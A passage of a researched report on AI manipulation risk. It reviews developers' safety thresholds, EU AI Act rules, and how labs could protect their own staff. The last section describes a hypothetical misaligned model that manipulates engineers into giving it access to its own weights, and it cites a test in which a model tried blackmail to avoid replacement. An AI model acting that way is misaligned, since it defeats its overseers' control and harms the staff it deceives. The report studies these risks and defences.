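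Interviews help rule out coincidence as the whole explanation. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code said the prospect of repaying victims led its chief executive to review its defenses. It then added new detection models, payment holds and clearer warnings, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Another firm said the industry had become more responsive "because we have to pay people out". Firms that were already repaying victims described smaller changes, as one would expect if having to repay victims was the reason for the changes.

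The evaluation can't show whether the rule works against slow scams because, to compare periods fairly, it counted only scams reported within six months. A firm that represents fraud victims told the evaluators that its investment-fraud cases took up to 18 months on average to be reported, but the rule gives victims only 13 months to claim. A victim whose online friend spent a year gaining her trust may therefore discover the fraud too late to claim.

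The evaluators found no evidence that people take less care when they expect a refund. Herley's reasoning suggests they would, because a customer who bears none of the loss has even less reason to follow advice. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of care, and 0.5% because the customer had invented the scam. But firms said carelessness was hard to prove, and only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the refund rule existed. People can't become careless because of a rule they have never heard of, so the effect will need to be tested again if awareness grows.

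The costs are close to the benefits if the rule also pushed fraud into payments it doesn't cover.

| Effect | £ million per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in losses measured so far | +73 |
| Further fall, if scams that surface later follow the same pattern | +18 |
| Rise in scams using foreign payments, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention and claims | −44 to −56 |
| Net effect | −4 to +8 |

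The evaluators think the true net benefit is probably positive, because fraud would otherwise have grown. The table also leaves out some effects they could not price, including victims' distress and the nuisance to honest customers.

Some interviewees objected that the rule charges the wrong companies, or too few of them. Many scams begin on a social network or with a phone call, but the rule does not make online platforms or telephone companies pay anything. A bank gets involved only at the end, when the victim may already trust the scammer completely. The PSR plans a formal consultation on the policy in December 2026.

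### AI developers' own thresholds

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached the "medium" risk level in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harms must also be measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on its rules against political manipulation, campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of misuse.

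By those criteria the decision is defensible. The losses people reported to the FBI in 2025 total about a tenth of $200 billion. But a threshold that high will exclude almost any harm made up of many separate losses, and deception usually harms people in this way. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a "research category", the company's label for abilities that need more study. Social engineering remains only as part of one such category, which covers models that could carry out a long attack without human direction. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

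OpenAI's framework still sets a threshold for attacks on software. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an upcoming model had reached the framework's highest level for hacking. The framework has no comparable level for persuasion.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. The April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps the threshold and adds lower warning levels for some risks, but not for manipulation or hacking.

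If a model reaches the threshold, Google has to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it to the public. Google considers, among other things, whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. If so, it may conclude that its own model adds little risk. That is reasonable for one company, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard. The threshold also covers only misuse by others, so it would not apply to a product that Google itself designed to keep people talking or buying.

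Anthropic has been more hesitant to set a formal threshold. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said that persuasion was not understood well enough to include in its commitments. Its main safeguard is a rule in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, in which Anthropic tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. The rule applies to ordinary conversations that a threshold for catastrophic risk would not cover, but it protects people only to the extent that training gets Claude to follow it.

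### What developers measure

Some developers now report on manipulation when they release a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists it as one of four risk domains, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside hacking and weapons of mass destruction. A Google representative told Axios that the company's new tests include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes measuring how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds, as Akbulut and colleagues did in their study.

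It makes sense to measure both, because that study found that one does not reliably predict the other. But these tests measure the danger from a model, not how well anything protects the person talking to it. Prompt injection tests do measure protection, as in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which gave attack success rates with and without added safeguards. A comparable test for people would report how many participants a model manipulated with and without a warning or a protective assistant.

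A formal threshold also doesn't reliably predict how a model behaves. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization and child sexual abuse in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. In August 2025, even the most cautious model they tested tried to do so in about a quarter of cases on clearly harmful topics. When they tested newer models six months later, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without a jailbreak.

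The company with a manipulation threshold had the most compliant model of the three, while the company that had dropped the category had one of the best at refusing. A model can be willing to argue for something terrible without being persuasive enough to cross a threshold, so compliance and the threshold concern different things. All three developers have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed.

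### What European law requires

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques distort people's behavior by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

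Researchers disagree about whether to define manipulation by its method or its result, and Article 5 requires both. It doesn't require proof of intent, because a system can break the rule through an effect that nobody intended. But it covers only manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which leaves out many cases. In the bookstore experiment, chatbots tripled the share of people choosing promoted books, but the harm to each reader was an e-book they might have liked less. The airline chatbot that exploited a customer's lack of money is a harder case, because a court might not consider the $270 at stake a significant loss.

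Article 50, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure would matter most to people who believe they have met a human friend, but the criminals who deceive them are already breaking the law and are unlikely to label their chatbots. Honest companies will comply, but the article does not require a chatbot to disclose that someone has instructed it to change the user's mind, which was the disclosure that worked in the British experiment.

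The third part of the European approach is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. Signatories must assess four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code's description of manipulation focuses on large populations and powerful decision-makers more than on harm to individuals, such as a person losing her savings.

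The Code seems to have changed what OpenAI says it is responsible for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to comply with the Code and a California law, lists harmful manipulation as one of its four main risks. It describes three levels of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It also says that monitoring a model after release may be a better defense than testing it beforehand.

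Monitoring can find influence operations, which may be visible only as a pattern across many accounts, but it is a poor way to learn that a new model is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues needed a controlled experiment to detect a gain in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o. The law has made OpenAI put manipulation back on its list of risks, but so far there is no level at which the company would have to act.

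### Protecting a developer's own staff

If protection lags because the losses fall on someone else, we would expect AI developers to protect at least their own employees well. A model that works inside the company talks to engineers who can change its permissions or copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model). If it manipulated one of them, the developer would be the first to suffer.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers have neglected this danger. It describes a hypothetical model that helps with safety research and earns the team's trust. The model then asks for wider access, suggests that delay could cost lives, and finally persuades someone to let it examine its own weights. The paper cites a simulation in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs to avoid being replaced. This shows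 that the model would attempt blackmail in a scenario built to tempt it, but not that a real engineer would have given in.

They propose that a developer write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular use of a model is acceptably safe. It could make any of three claims:

1. The model is unable to manipulate staff. The developer would have experts draw out the model's full abilities and show that it still consistently fails tests of manipulation. It could also show that the model lacks something manipulation requires, such as long-term planning or an understanding of what other people believe.
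2. The company can control the model. It would monitor conversations for manipulation, limit how the model presents information to employees, and strengthen both its staff and its technical defenses. It would then test whether these measures stop a model that is trying to manipulate people.
3. The model is trustworthy and would not try. Evidence could come from situations that tempt it to misbehave, but a model that recognizes the test may behave well only for that reason. Dassanayake and colleagues consider current methods largely insufficient for this claim.

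In 2025 they thought developers could still rely on the first claim. That is harder to defend now that an AI has out-argued champion debaters. Still, changing a stranger's opinion of a policy is much easier than getting an engineer to hand over a model's weights.

The first claim would also take a lot of evidence to support. If a model failed to manipulate any of 100 test subjects, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, it would manipulate 30 people in a company where 1,000 use it. To bring that number below one, the developer would need about 3,000 tests with no successful manipulation. Simulated employees would be cheaper to test, but in the warden study they responded quite differently from real people.

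The second claim can hold even if some employees are easy to fool. The workplace phishing trials give little reason to expect that training engineers to resist manipulation would help much, but a company can limit what one deceived engineer can do. OpenAI already lists approval by more than one person among its protections for model weights, so a model that had manipulated one engineer would still need another person's approval.
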